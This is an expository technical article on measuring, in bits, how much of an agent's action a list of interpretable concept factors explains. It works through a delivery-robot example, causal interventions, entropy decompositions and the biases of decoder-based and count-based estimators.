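# Measuring whether interpretable concept factors suffice to explain an agent's action

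## What it means for concepts to explain an action

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine's behaviour by naming a few features of its situation that people understand. Suppose a delivery robot halts at a crossing, and its operator says it halted because the signal was red. The robot's camera supplied perhaps a million numbers at that moment, but the operator's explanation mentions one fact. Tools from information theory, which quantifies uncertainty, and from the theory of causation can measure how much of the robot's behaviour that fact determines.

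### Agents and policies

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually repeatedly. Its observation is the information it takes in at a given moment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) distinguishes the observation from the state, the full description of the situation, because an agent often has access to only part of the state. The survey covers more than 250 papers on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards.

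A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes and remembers into an action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, written π(a|o), and the agent samples an action according to those probabilities.

Saulières sorts explanations by whether they target the whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or one action in one situation. The operator's sentence about the red signal explains a single action, but checking the sentence also requires knowing what the robot does when the signal is green.

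The delivery robot will serve as the example throughout, so its rule needs stating exactly. It stops if the signal is red or a pedestrian is ahead, and otherwise it drives on. The signal is red half the time, a pedestrian is ahead half the time, and the two are independent. A lamp on the kerb is on exactly when the signal is red. The lamp is in the camera's view, but the robot does not read it. That leaves four situations, each with probability 1/4:

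| Signal | Pedestrian ahead | Kerb lamp | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | yes | on | stop |
| red | no | on | stop |
| green | yes | off | stop |
| green | no | off | go |

### Concept factors and where they come from

A concept factor is a named, human-understandable variable computed from the observation, such as "pedestrian ahead". Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a broader definition that admits any feature an expert considers relevant. Its examples, from a team game of tag, are the location of the nearest enemy and the opposing team's strategy. A strategy is much harder to infer from a single observation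 than a red light is. According to the dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), what should count as a concept for an acting agent remains open. It notes that most work assumes easily perceived phenomena, and it raises the question of what happens when concepts depend on one another.

The simplest way to obtain a factor is to have a person supply it. In the tag example, the expert provides an "oracle", a function that returns the true concept values for any observation. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a project on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in which people labelled screens with concepts such as "skeleton on left" and "not on ladder". Because a person decides each label, it refers to the concept it names. However, such labels are expensive and cover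 only concepts that someone thought of in advance.

A less laborious way is to label some examples and train a detector on them. The best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), takes a trained neural network and runs two sets of inputs through it, one that shows the concept and one that does not. It records the activations at a chosen layer and fits a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept, and a new input counts as having the concept if its activations fall on the concept's side. If the detector works well, the network's activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use that information. For example, it could represent the kerb lamp without using it to choose an action.

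The third route adds labels only at the end. An algorithm looks for recurring structure in the network's activations, and people then work out what each piece of structure stands for, for instance by looking at the images that activate it most. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) computes the names instead. Its agents, which play a team combat game, learn a set of unnamed concept slots. For each slot, the method measures how strongly the reconstruction of each known part of the observation depends on it, then names the slot after the part it matches best. One slot was named "action history" because it matched the record of the agent's last action; others were named after individual enemies, teammates or movement. Each name reflects only the slot's strongest association, so it is a hypothesis that needs checking. Yeh and colleagues also cite a result that fully unsupervised learning cannot find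 meaningful features unless the designer builds in suitable assumptions.

### Explaining a finished agent, or building one that uses only the factors

Everything so far could apply to an existing agent that nobody designed to be understandable. Explaining such an agent is called post-hoc explanation. The alternative, intrinsic explanation, is to build the agent so that its policy is readable from the start.

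The usual intrinsic design for concepts is a bottleneck. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) splits the policy into two functions. The first, f, turns the observation into concept estimates, and the second, π_act, chooses the action from those estimates alone, so that π(a|o) = π_act(a|f(o)). If two such agents collide, an engineer can check the estimates to see which agent misjudged its teammate's position.

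A bottleneck agent computes its action from the factors alone, so they determine the action except for any random draw at the end. The estimates may still not match their labels, because a graded score can carry information that its label doesn't describe. This problem, called leakage, is covered later. An agent explained only after training may respond to anything in the observation, so the claim that a list of factors explains its actions has to be tested. Most of the measures in the following sections are for this second case.

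Choosing which concepts an agent should have is a different problem from explaining its actions, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) choose a small subset from a large bank of yes/no concepts written by people or language models. They call a concept decision-relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse states that require different actions. To score a subset, they compare the expected future reward of the same action in each pair of states that the subset cannot tell apart, and take the largest gap. A small gap guarantees that an agent restricted to those concepts loses little reward.

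Choosing concepts by their decision-relevance is sensible when designing an agent, but it is the wrong way to explain an agent's actions. Suppose the delivery robot had a fault and stopped only for red signals. "Pedestrian ahead" would still be decision-relevant, because driving on has very different consequences when somebody is in the road. But an explanation of the faulty robot's actions would have to leave the concept out, because it has no effect on them.

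### Uncertainty, in bits

To say how much of an action the factors settle, one needs a measure of how unsettled it was. The standard one is entropy, which the lecture notes *Entropy and Divergence* describe as a measure of the uncertainty or variability of a random variable. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy computed with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A variable that always takes the same value has entropy 0. For a given number of possible values, entropy is highest when all are equally likely. The roll of a fair die has entropy log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

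Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x).

If someone reveals whether the die came up odd or even, three faces remain possible, and the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. On average, knowing X never raises the uncertainty about Y, although a particular value of X may leave an observer less certain than before.

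Mutual information is the difference between the two, or, in the words of Xie's lecture notes on information theory, the reduction in the uncertainty of one variable "due to the knowledge of the other":

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For the die and its parity, this comes to exactly 1 bit. For the robot, Y is the action and X is the list of factors. The action's entropy is about 0.81 bits, which the next section derives and uses as its baseline.

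Mutual information is symmetric. A die roll and its parity carry one bit about each other, and so do the signal and the kerb lamp. Mutual information therefore can't show that the signal controls the lamp rather than the reverse, which requires a different kind of model.

### Causes and interventions

A structural causal model, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) credits to Judea Pearl, describes a system by stating how each variable gets its value. Some variables are exogenous: the model takes them from outside and gives only their probabilities. Every other variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, and possibly from exogenous noise. For the robot the model has four lines:

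- Signal := U₁
- Pedestrian := U₂
- Lamp := Signal
- Action := stop if Signal is red or Pedestrian is yes, otherwise go

U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coin tosses. The sign := assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left, as in a computer program. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) stresses that an assignment has this direction in addition to making the two sides equal. Lamp := Signal and Signal := Lamp would produce the same records of lamps and signals, but they describe different streets, because the signal controls the lamp only in the first.

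An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. The intervention do(X=x) replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Under do(Lamp=on), the third line becomes Lamp := on, as if a mechanic had wired the lamp to stay lit. The signal keeps changing as before, and the robot behaves as before because its equation does not mention the lamp. A more general intervention replaces the equation with another rule instead of a constant, for example by wiring the lamp to a fresh coin toss. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) defines interventions in this general form.

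Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose a model of this type for agents in general. The action is a function of causal factors and some noise. Non-causal factors also contribute to what the agent observes, but intervening on them does not change the action. Their example is the score display in an Atari game. They also require the two groups of factors to be statistically independent. The kerb lamp fails that condition because it copies the signal perfectly but has no effect on the robot. Real streets and games are full of such copies, so independence seems too strong a requirement.

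Intervening on a concept can mean two things, which Yeh and colleagues trace to two causal pictures. In one, the concept shapes the input and the input shapes the output, so intervening means changing the scene (turning the signal red) and letting the agent process the new image. In the other, the input determines the concept values, which alone determine the output, so intervening means overwriting a concept value inside the agent. The second picture presupposes that the concepts are sufficient. It fits bottleneck agents, but for a finished agent it would assume what is being tested.

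*Prism* (2026) reports an experiment of the second type on a bottleneck agent that plays Go and assigns one concept to each position. In each of 500 positions, the experimenters replaced the assigned concept with five alternatives in turn. The agent's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials, which shows that the concept has a causal influence on the move. The other 30.6% are harder to interpret because two concepts can lead to the same move.

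### How much do the factors settle, and is the list complete?

Given a list of factors, how much of the action do they settle, and how would we know that the list is complete?

Many concept methods don't test whether their concepts suffice to explain a model's output. Yeh and colleagues point out that a TCAV score can show that a concept is related to the output even if the most important concept is missing from the list. They suggest judging the list as a whole with a completeness score. This is the accuracy of the best predictor that sees only the concept scores, divided by the accuracy of the original model, with the accuracy of random guessing first subtracted from both.

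An example shows why the factors have to be judged together. A model receives m independent fair bits and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. All m bits together determine the output, so the score is 1. If any one bit is removed, the rest predict the output no better than guessing, and the score falls to 0. Someone who tested the bits one at a time would conclude that none of them was related to the output.

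Predicting the robot's action doesn't answer the second part of the question, because a list with "lamp on" in place of "signal red" would predict it equally well. From here on, "complete" has a causal meaning: a list is complete if changing anything else in the observation, while holding the listed factors fixed, doesn't change the probabilities of the agent's actions. A claim of completeness must also state which situations it covers. "Signal red" and "pedestrian ahead" are complete for the four situations in the table, but they might not be for a street with roadworks.

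Whether concepts explain an action is separate from whether the action was good. A single factor completely explains what the faulty robot does when it ignores pedestrians, but the robot is still dangerous. *Prism* tests the two separately. Besides overwriting concepts, it suppresses them one at a time by having the agent play a random legal move whenever the suppressed concept is active. Suppressing one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, lowered the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. For 60 others the drop was below 5%, even though overwriting the concept usually changes the move. Suppressing a concept that is rarely active can have little effect on the win rate, even if the concept strongly influences the move when it is active.

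Whether people like an explanation or can use it is a separate question. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) defines an interpretable method as one whose explanations non-experts can understand and, ultimately, use to predict what the model will do. That requirement is reasonable, and testing it requires human participants. In one such test, which Yeh and colleagues describe, 50 participants had to say whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on the caption beneath it. Only 52% answered correctly using saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, but participants were almost always right with TCAV scores.

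But the experimenters could mark participants right or wrong only because they had independently established what each classifier relied on. Without that knowledge, a convincing explanation may be false. Lu and colleagues cite an example from the Atari game Breakout. Saliency maps highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that agents learn to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the highlighting disappeared.

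## Action entropy as the baseline

Suppose the delivery robot is on a street so busy that somebody is in front of it 99% of the time, and the signal is still red half the time. The robot now stops in 99.5% of situations, so always predicting "stop", without looking at the street, is right 99.5% of the time. An explanation that predicts the robot's actions with 99.5% accuracy may therefore explain nothing, because those actions hardly vary.

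Accuracy also misleads on the original street, where the robot stops in three situations out of four. Always predicting "stop" is right 75% of the time, and so is predicting from the signal, since that prediction is always right on red and right half the time on green. Judged by accuracy, the signal adds nothing, although a red signal determines the action. The completeness score that Yeh and colleagues suggest has a related problem. It subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% for two actions, so an empty list of concepts would score (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 for this robot.

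Action entropy, H(A), is a better baseline. It is the uncertainty about the action, in bits, before anything about the observation is known, over a stated set of situations. On the busy street it is only 0.045 bits, so there is very little to explain. On the original street, "stop" has probability 3/4 and "go" has probability 1/4, so

H(A) = −(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.811 bits.

The value of a list of factors is then the amount of this uncertainty that it removes.

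### Splitting the entropy into three parts

Let O be the observation and F a list of factors computed from it. Someone who learns F, and then the whole of O, goes from an uncertainty of H(A) to H(A|F) and then to H(A|F,O). Writing each step as a difference gives

H(A) = [H(A) − H(A|F)] + [H(A|F) − H(A|F,O)] + H(A|F,O).

The first bracket is the mutual information I(A;F). The second is the conditional mutual information I(A;O|F), which measures what the rest of the observation adds for someone who already has the factors. Because O determines F, anyone who has O also has F, so H(A|F,O) is the same as H(A|O). The result is

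H(A) = I(A;F) + I(A;O|F) + H(A|O).

The action entropy is the sum of the part the factors explain, the additional part the rest of the observation O explains, and the policy's own randomness. If the agent remembers earlier observations, O has to include that memory. Otherwise, the memory's effects will be counted as part of the policy's randomness.

The explained share is I(A;F)/H(A). *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) states that conditional entropy lies between 0 and the unconditional entropy, so the share lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the action is independent of the factors and 1 when the factors determine the action. If the agent always takes the same action, H(A) is 0 and the share is undefined.

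When the robot's signal is red, which is half the time, its action is certain. When the signal is green, one bit of uncertainty remains because a pedestrian may or may not be ahead. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the signal explains 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, or 38% of the action's entropy. Signal and pedestrian together explain all 0.811 bits because the robot is deterministic. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) gives the general rule that when an output is a function of an input, their mutual information equals the output's entropy.

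If a random fault makes the robot do the opposite of what its rule requires 10% of the time, it drives on with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the action entropy rises to 0.881 bits. Even someone who sees everything the robot sees still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty, because they can't predict the fault. Someone who sees only the signal has the same 0.469 bits when it is red, but a full bit when it is green, since stopping and going are then equally likely. The average is 0.735 bits, so the signal explains 0.147 of the 0.881 bits.

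| Robot | Explained by the signal | Left in the rest of the observation | Random | H(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.811 |
| Flips 10% of actions | 0.147 | 0.266 | 0.469 | 0.881 |

(The second row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

### Two denominators

The share of action entropy that the signal explains has fallen from 38% to 17%, although the robot's rule uses the signal exactly as before. More than half of the action entropy now comes from random flips, which no factor in the observation could explain. Subtracting the entropy due to these flips, H(A|O), leaves the explainable part, I(A;O) = H(A) − H(A|O), which is 0.412 bits here. With this as the denominator, the signal's share is 36%.

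The right denominator depends on the question. A person deciding whether to step in front of the robot needs to know how well the factors predict what it will do. A random flip is as dangerous to that person as a missing factor, so H(A) is the right denominator. I(A;O) is the right denominator for an engineer who wants to know whether the list omits something the robot responds to. Signal and pedestrian together explain only 47% of the faulty robot's action entropy, but 100% of I(A;O), so adding factors could not improve the prediction.

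The second denominator can make an explanation of a nearly random agent look better than it is. If the robot flipped 45% of its actions, the two factors would still explain 100% of the explainable part, but that part would be only about 0.005 of the 0.998 bits of action entropy. A percentage should therefore come with the number of bits it represents.

A score in bits is also hard to interpret without the action entropy. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes a score by Nguyen and Martínez (2020) that uses the mutual information between a concept-level explanation and a model's output. A score of 0.3 bits would be a large part of the robot's action entropy, but a small part of the entropy of an agent choosing among a hundred moves. The kerb lamp would score exactly as well as the signal, so DFKI goes too far when it takes a high score as a sign that the explanation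 is correct as well as complete.

Using I(A;O) requires an estimate of the policy's randomness. An engineer with access to the policy can read off its action probabilities, or present the same observation many times and count the actions. Recorded behaviour alone is less useful because observations such as camera images rarely repeat exactly.

### The same measure in statistics

Statisticians call the explained share the uncertainty coefficient, often credited to Henri Theil, but they use that name for two different quantities. *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* (2025) gives a symmetric version, which doubles the mutual information and divides it by the sum of both variables' entropies. This version equals 1 only if each variable determines the other. For the reliable robot, signal and pedestrian together have an entropy of 2 bits, so the symmetric coefficient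 is 2 × 0.811/(2 + 0.811), or 58%, even though they determine every action. It is below 100% because you can't tell from a stop which combination of signal and pedestrian caused it. That doesn't affect whether the factors explain the action, so the asymmetric version, I(A;F)/H(A), is the appropriate measure.

A closer relative comes from choice models, which predict what people will choose, for example whether they will take the bus or drive. Analysts often judge these models by McFadden's pseudo-R², which Stat-Ease's *McFadden Pseudo R-Squared* gives as

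R² = 1 − ln L / ln L₀.

L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to all the choices people made. L₀ is the same probability for a null model, which has no explanatory variables and predicts the overall choice frequencies in every case. Dividing −ln L₀ by the number of cases gives H(A), the entropy of the observed choices. If the fitted model has the right probabilities for each value of the factors, dividing −ln L by the number of cases gives H(A|F). Then R² is 1 − H(A|F)/H(A), the explained share. In the robot's four situations, a model that uses only the signal has ln L = 2 ln(1/2) = −1.386 and the null model has ln L₀ = 3 ln(3/4) + ln(1/4) = −2.249, so R² is again 38%.

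The "usefulness" test in Hauser's *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models* (1978) measures the percentage of entropy that a model explains. Hauser used it to give the pseudo-R², also known as the likelihood ratio index, a basis in information theory. The documentation for JMP, a statistics program, likewise defines "RSquare (U)" as the proportion of the total uncertainty attributed to the model fit. Hauser also proposed measures of "explainable uncertainty" for when the analyst observes how often people make each choice. These frequencies show how much a choice varies when the circumstances stay the same, and the second denominator requires this information.

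The choice of null model matters as much in discrete choice models as the choice of baseline does for agents. Analysts typically use either the overall frequencies of the options or a model in which all options are equally likely (Mokhtarian, 2016, *Discrete choice models' ρ2*). If the reliable robot's actions are treated as equally likely, the signal's share rises from 38% to 50%. But a model that uses no factors and only reflects that the robot usually stops would already score 19%, and using action entropy as the baseline is meant to remove this credit for easy predictions.

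Hauser's solution was to use a series of increasingly powerful null models to measure what the overall frequencies contribute, then what the restrictions on the available options add, and finally what the explanatory variables add. The second step is useful for agents too. In a board game, the rules exclude many moves in any position, and a list of concepts shouldn't get credit for predicting that the agent will play a legal move.

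### Why single-factor shares do not add up

The shares of action entropy that factors explain separately don't always add up to the share they explain together, as the odd-or-even example in the previous section shows. The two-bit case of that example is called the exclusive-or. Suppose a warehouse robot turns left if exactly one of two lamps is lit, and right otherwise, and each lamp is lit half the time, independently of the other. The action entropy is 1 bit. Each lamp alone explains 0% of it, and the two together explain 100%.

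Garner and McGill (1956), in *The Relation Between Information and Variance Analyses*, worked out the accounting for an outcome y and two predictors w and x. In the notation used here, it is

I(y;w,x) = I(y;w) + I(y;x) + interaction,

where the interaction is the information that only the combination of the two predictors provides. For the warehouse robot it is the whole bit. For the delivery robot, signal and pedestrian provide 0.311 bits each and 0.811 together, so the interaction is 0.189.

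The interaction can also be negative. The signal and the kerb lamp each provide 0.311 bits about the delivery robot's action, but together they still provide only 0.311, so the interaction is −0.311. Garner and McGill show that this can happen only when the predictors are associated with each other. They conclude that valid statements can then be made only about the combination, not about either predictor separately. If two predictors are perfect copies, one of the contributions must be dropped, but the arithmetic can't determine which. Garner and McGill recommend designing experiments with independent predictors, but note that this is usually impossible for successive events in a time series. An agent that acts repeatedly has this problem because what it observes now depends on what it observed and did before.

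So ranking factors by their single shares and keeping the highest is a poor way to build a list. It would discard both lamps in the warehouse, and it might keep both the signal and the kerb lamp on the street.

### Many situations or a single observation

The phrase "action entropy" is also a common name for the entropy of a policy's action probabilities at a single observation o, H(A|O=o). For a deterministic agent it is zero at every observation. The reliable delivery robot never hesitates anywhere, but its action entropy across the four situations is 0.811 bits. Averaged over observations, the entropy at a single observation gives H(A|O), the random part of the decomposition. Anyone who used it as the baseline would be dividing by the one part that factors in the observation can't explain. (Explaining one particular action requires a pointwise version of information, which a later section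 covers.)

Pooling actions from an agent's logs avoids that mistake, but the result depends on what the logs record. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) computes action entropy from the frequencies of the action types in an agent's recorded runs. One of the paper's test agents, built on a language model, always follows the same two-step path. Its action entropy is 1 bit because the two steps occur equally often, while the entropy of its complete paths is 0. Anyone who knew which step the agent had reached could predict its action perfectly.

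Arigbabu also ran a study-planning agent in two software frameworks, LangChain and Google ADK, with a different language model in each. Both versions had an action entropy of 2.322 bits, which is log₂ 5, the entropy of five equally frequent steps. The values match because he converted both sets of logs to the same five-step format, and he warns that the match is not evidence that the two systems behave identically. His measure doesn't condition on what the agents observed, so it can supply a baseline but not the share of the entropy that concept factors explain.

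### Which situations count, and how finely to divide actions

The explained share depends on both the policy and the situations in which it is measured. The robot follows the same rule on all three streets, but the signal explains a different share of the action entropy on each. It explains 38% on the original street, where a pedestrian is ahead half the time, 96% on a quiet street, where a pedestrian is ahead 1% of the time, and 11% on the busy street.

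Any choice of situations affects how much each factor appears to explain. Situations sampled from the robot's daily work show what usually determines its actions, but they give almost no weight to a rare factor, even one that decides whether somebody gets hurt. On the quiet street, "pedestrian ahead" alone explains about 1%. A test set with equal numbers of each situation would reveal the pedestrian's influence, but it wouldn't reflect how often each situation occurs on the real street. A reported share is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the situations used to measure it.

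The results also depend on how actions are divided. Suppose the reliable robot brakes hard for a pedestrian and gently for a red signal alone. If hard and gentle braking count as separate actions, the action entropy on the original street rises to 1.5 bits. The signal alone then explains 33% of it and the pedestrian alone 67%, whereas each explained 38% when both kinds of braking counted as one action. Both divisions are valid, but the coarse one can't show what determines how hard the robot brakes.

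For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the share breaks down. Garner and McGill give a formula for the entropy of a normally distributed quantity with variance V, sorted into bins of width m:

H = ½ log₂(2πeV) − log₂ m.

Halving the bin width adds one bit to both the total action entropy and the entropy that remains once the factors are known, so the difference between them, the explained information, doesn't change. For example, if knowing the factors reduces the standard deviation of a steering angle from 10 degrees to 5, the factors explain ½ log₂(100/25) = 1 bit. With bins of one degree, the action entropy is 5.37 bits, so the factors explain 19% of it. With bins of a tenth of a degree, they explain 12%, and this share keeps shrinking towards zero as the bins get finer.

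Dropping the bins doesn't help, because the entropy of a continuous quantity without bins, known as differential entropy, depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. If the engineer records the same steering in full turns instead of degrees, the action entropy is −3.12 bits and the share becomes −32%. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) describes the same failure in McFadden's R², which can exceed 1 and gives a better model a worse score when both entropies are negative. To fix this, the paper takes the ratio of exp(2h) instead of h, where h is the differential entropy. For normal distributions this is the ratio of the variances, so the steering factors explain 1 − 25/100 = 75%, a figure that doesn't depend on bins or units. Another option is to report the explained information in bits without dividing it, although for a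 deterministic policy with continuous actions a complete list of factors would explain infinitely many bits.

### Splitting a web agent's entropy by its stated intentions

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) split the action entropy of agents that carry out tasks on websites to predict whether a run will fail. At each step, they query the agent ten times with the same task, history and current page. Each time, the agent states its intention, an action (such as clicking a button) and the change it expects on the page. A program then groups the intentions by meaning, and likewise the expected changes.

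The entropy of the ten sampled actions then splits into three parts: the reduction from knowing the stated intention, the further reduction from knowing the expected change, and the remaining variation that neither statement accounts for. The algebra resembles the decomposition above, but Pan and colleagues are dividing the policy's randomness at one observation, H(A|O=o). The page and history are the same in all ten queries, so the observation can't account for differences between the samples.

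Unlike factors of the observation, the agent's statements can account for some of this variation, because the agent generates them along with the action and they can also vary from one query to the next. If the intention accounts for most of the variation, the agent's actions follow its stated plans, but this doesn't explain why it formed one plan and not another. The expected change explains even less, since "the calendar will open" nearly states that the agent is about to click on the calendar.

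In one run, an agent had to set a due date in January 2030. It clicked "Previous Month" twice instead of opening the list of years, then clicked on a day, which closed the calendar. At that step, its ten samples named seven different page elements, none more than twice. The uncertainty about what it would click, given its stated intention, more than doubled from 0.78 to 1.70, so its stated intentions had become much less useful for predicting its clicks.

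The parts also depend on how the program groups the statements. If it counted all ten intentions as different, the intention would account for all of the variation simply because ten samples are so few. Pan and colleagues tried nine combinations of text encoder and grouping threshold on one model and benchmark. The entropy of the intentions varied noticeably, but a score combining all the uncertainty measures ranked the steps similarly (the median rank correlation between settings was 0.887). This ranking is consistent enough for an alarm, but it gives less reason to trust the exact size of any one part.

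Plain action entropy performed poorly as an alarm for failing runs. Across two benchmarks and four models, it caught 11.2% of them when at most 20% of successful runs could be stopped by mistake. A predictor that used the intention part and the remainder of the entropy, along with four other consistency measures, caught 33.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting the entropy, because that predictor had 18 inputs and plain action entropy was a single number.

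## Estimating the explained share from recorded behaviour

The explained shares of the delivery robot came from a table that gave every situation and its probability. For a real agent nobody has such a table. An engineer has recordings of what the agent observed and did, and has to estimate H(A|F), the uncertainty about the action once the factors are known, from those. The usual tool is a decoder, a model that predicts the agent's action from the factors alone. The procedure has six steps:

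1. Run the agent for many episodes in the situations of interest. (An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one delivery.) At every step, record the action and the observation, including anything the agent remembers.
2. Compute the factors from each recorded observation.
3. Set some of the episodes aside for testing.
4. Train the decoder on the other episodes. For each combination of factor values f, it outputs a probability q(a|f) for every action a.
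5. On the test episodes, average −log₂ q(a|f) over the actions the agent took. This average is the log loss.
6. Estimate H(A) from the action frequencies in the test episodes, subtract the log loss, and divide the result by H(A).

Log loss, like entropy, is measured in bits. A decoder's loss is zero for an action it gave probability 1, one bit for an action it gave probability 1/2, and large for an action it gave a probability near 0.

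### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Let p(a|f) be the true probability of action a when the factors have the values f. With unlimited test data, the log loss equals

H(A|F) + Σ p(f) Σ p(a|f) log₂ [p(a|f) / q(a|f)].

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, averaged over the factor values. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. The log loss is therefore never less than H(A|F), so the share calculated from it is a lower bound on the true share.

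Suppose a decoder's only input is the delivery robot's signal. The robot always stops on red and stops half the time on green, but the decoder has learned stopping probabilities of 90% on red and 60% on green. Its log loss is 0.152 bits on red and 1.029 bits on green, which averages 0.591 bits. A perfect decoder would average 0.5. The action's entropy is 0.811 bits, so the estimated share is (0.811 − 0.591)/0.811, or 27%, while the true share is 38%.

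The guarantee applies to the average over unlimited data, so a decoder's loss on a small test set can be misleadingly low by chance. Trying twenty decoders and reporting the one with the lowest test loss makes this likely. Using a third group of episodes only to choose among decoders avoids this problem.

A low share can mean that the list lacks an important factor or that the decoder is too weak to use the listed factors. In the warehouse example, where a robot turns left if exactly one of two lamps is lit, a logistic regression on the two lamps can do no better than give each turn a probability of 1/2. Its log loss is 1 bit and the estimated share is 0%, although the lamps determine every turn. A more flexible decoder would reveal the problem. If several very different decoders reach about the same loss, a missing factor is the more plausible explanation, though this isn't proof.

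When the engineer also knows the policy's randomness, H(A|O), the information about the action that the list leaves out is at most the log loss minus H(A|O). The reliable delivery robot's policy has no randomness, so the imperfect decoder above shows that a list containing only the signal leaves out at most 0.591 bits; the true figure is 0.5 bits.

### Usable information

Instead of treating a weak decoder as a source of error, one can make the choice of decoder part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by fixing a family V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(A|F) be the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach when it sees the factors, and H_V(A) the lowest it can reach with an empty input. The usable information is

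I_V(F→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|F).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that it is usually lower with the limited families of functions that people use in practice. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can use none of it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting the message increases the usable information.

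Processing a variable can increase its usable information about another variable, but never their mutual information. In the warehouse robot example, the two lamps give linear decoders no usable information about the turn. Adding the factor "exactly one lamp is lit", which is computed from the same two lamps, lets a linear decoder predict every turn.

This makes usable information well suited to explanations, because a list of factors is of little help to a person if only a large neural network can work out the action from it. An engineer could restrict V to short decision trees to measure how much of the action a person could plausibly infer by following a few rules. The share would be lower than with a neural network, and the gap would measure how much of the explanation depends on complicated combinations of factors. Researchers should name the decoder family whenever they report a share.

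The same approach can measure what a new factor adds to a list. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one predictor on a baseline plus the new information and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the new information, then compares their performance. Here the baseline would be the existing factors. Unlike the estimate for a whole list, this difference isn't a lower bound, because each predictor has its own excess loss. If the predictor that uses the new factor is further from its optimum than the other, the factor looks less useful than it is, and if it is closer, the factor looks more useful.

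### Spurious information from counting tables

When the factors take only a few values, one can calculate the mutual information without training a decoder, by counting how often each action occurs with each combination of factor values and treating the frequencies as probabilities. This "plug-in" estimate usually errs in the opposite direction from the decoder's, by overestimating the mutual information.

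For example, an agent might have four equally common actions and ten yes/no factors unrelated to them. The factors have 1,024 combinations, so 5,000 recorded steps give about five per combination. Five steps can't divide evenly among four actions, so within most combinations some action will be noticeably more common than the others by chance, and an estimate from the table includes this unevenness as information.

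Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error to first order. With n independent samples, the plug-in entropy of a variable with r values is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n). Mutual information is the sum of the two variables' entropies minus the entropy of the pair, which has rs possible values if the variables have r and s. The three errors combine to

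−(r − 1)/(2n) − (s − 1)/(2n) + (rs − 1)/(2n) = (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n).

The formula uses natural logarithms, so dividing its result by ln 2 converts it to bits. For the ten factors, it gives 1,023 × 3/10,000 = 0.307 nats, or about 0.44 bits. The action entropy is 2 bits, so ten irrelevant factors appear to explain 22% of it.

The formula is least reliable when the error is large, so subtracting its value from the estimate may not remove all of the error. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) restricts corrections of this type to samples in which every possible response occurs many times. The table here has 4,096 cells and only 5,000 samples. If all combinations of factors are equally likely, the exact expected error is about 0.53 bits, so subtracting 0.44 bits would leave some spurious information.

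The correction can also be too large. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) notes that the count (r − 1)(s − 1) applies if every combination of the two variables' values occurs in the data. A deterministic agent with a complete list of factors does not meet this condition, because only one action occurs with each combination of factor values. For the reliable delivery robot, a table of signal and pedestrian gives the correct share of 100% at any sample size, but with 50 samples the correction would lower it to about 95%.

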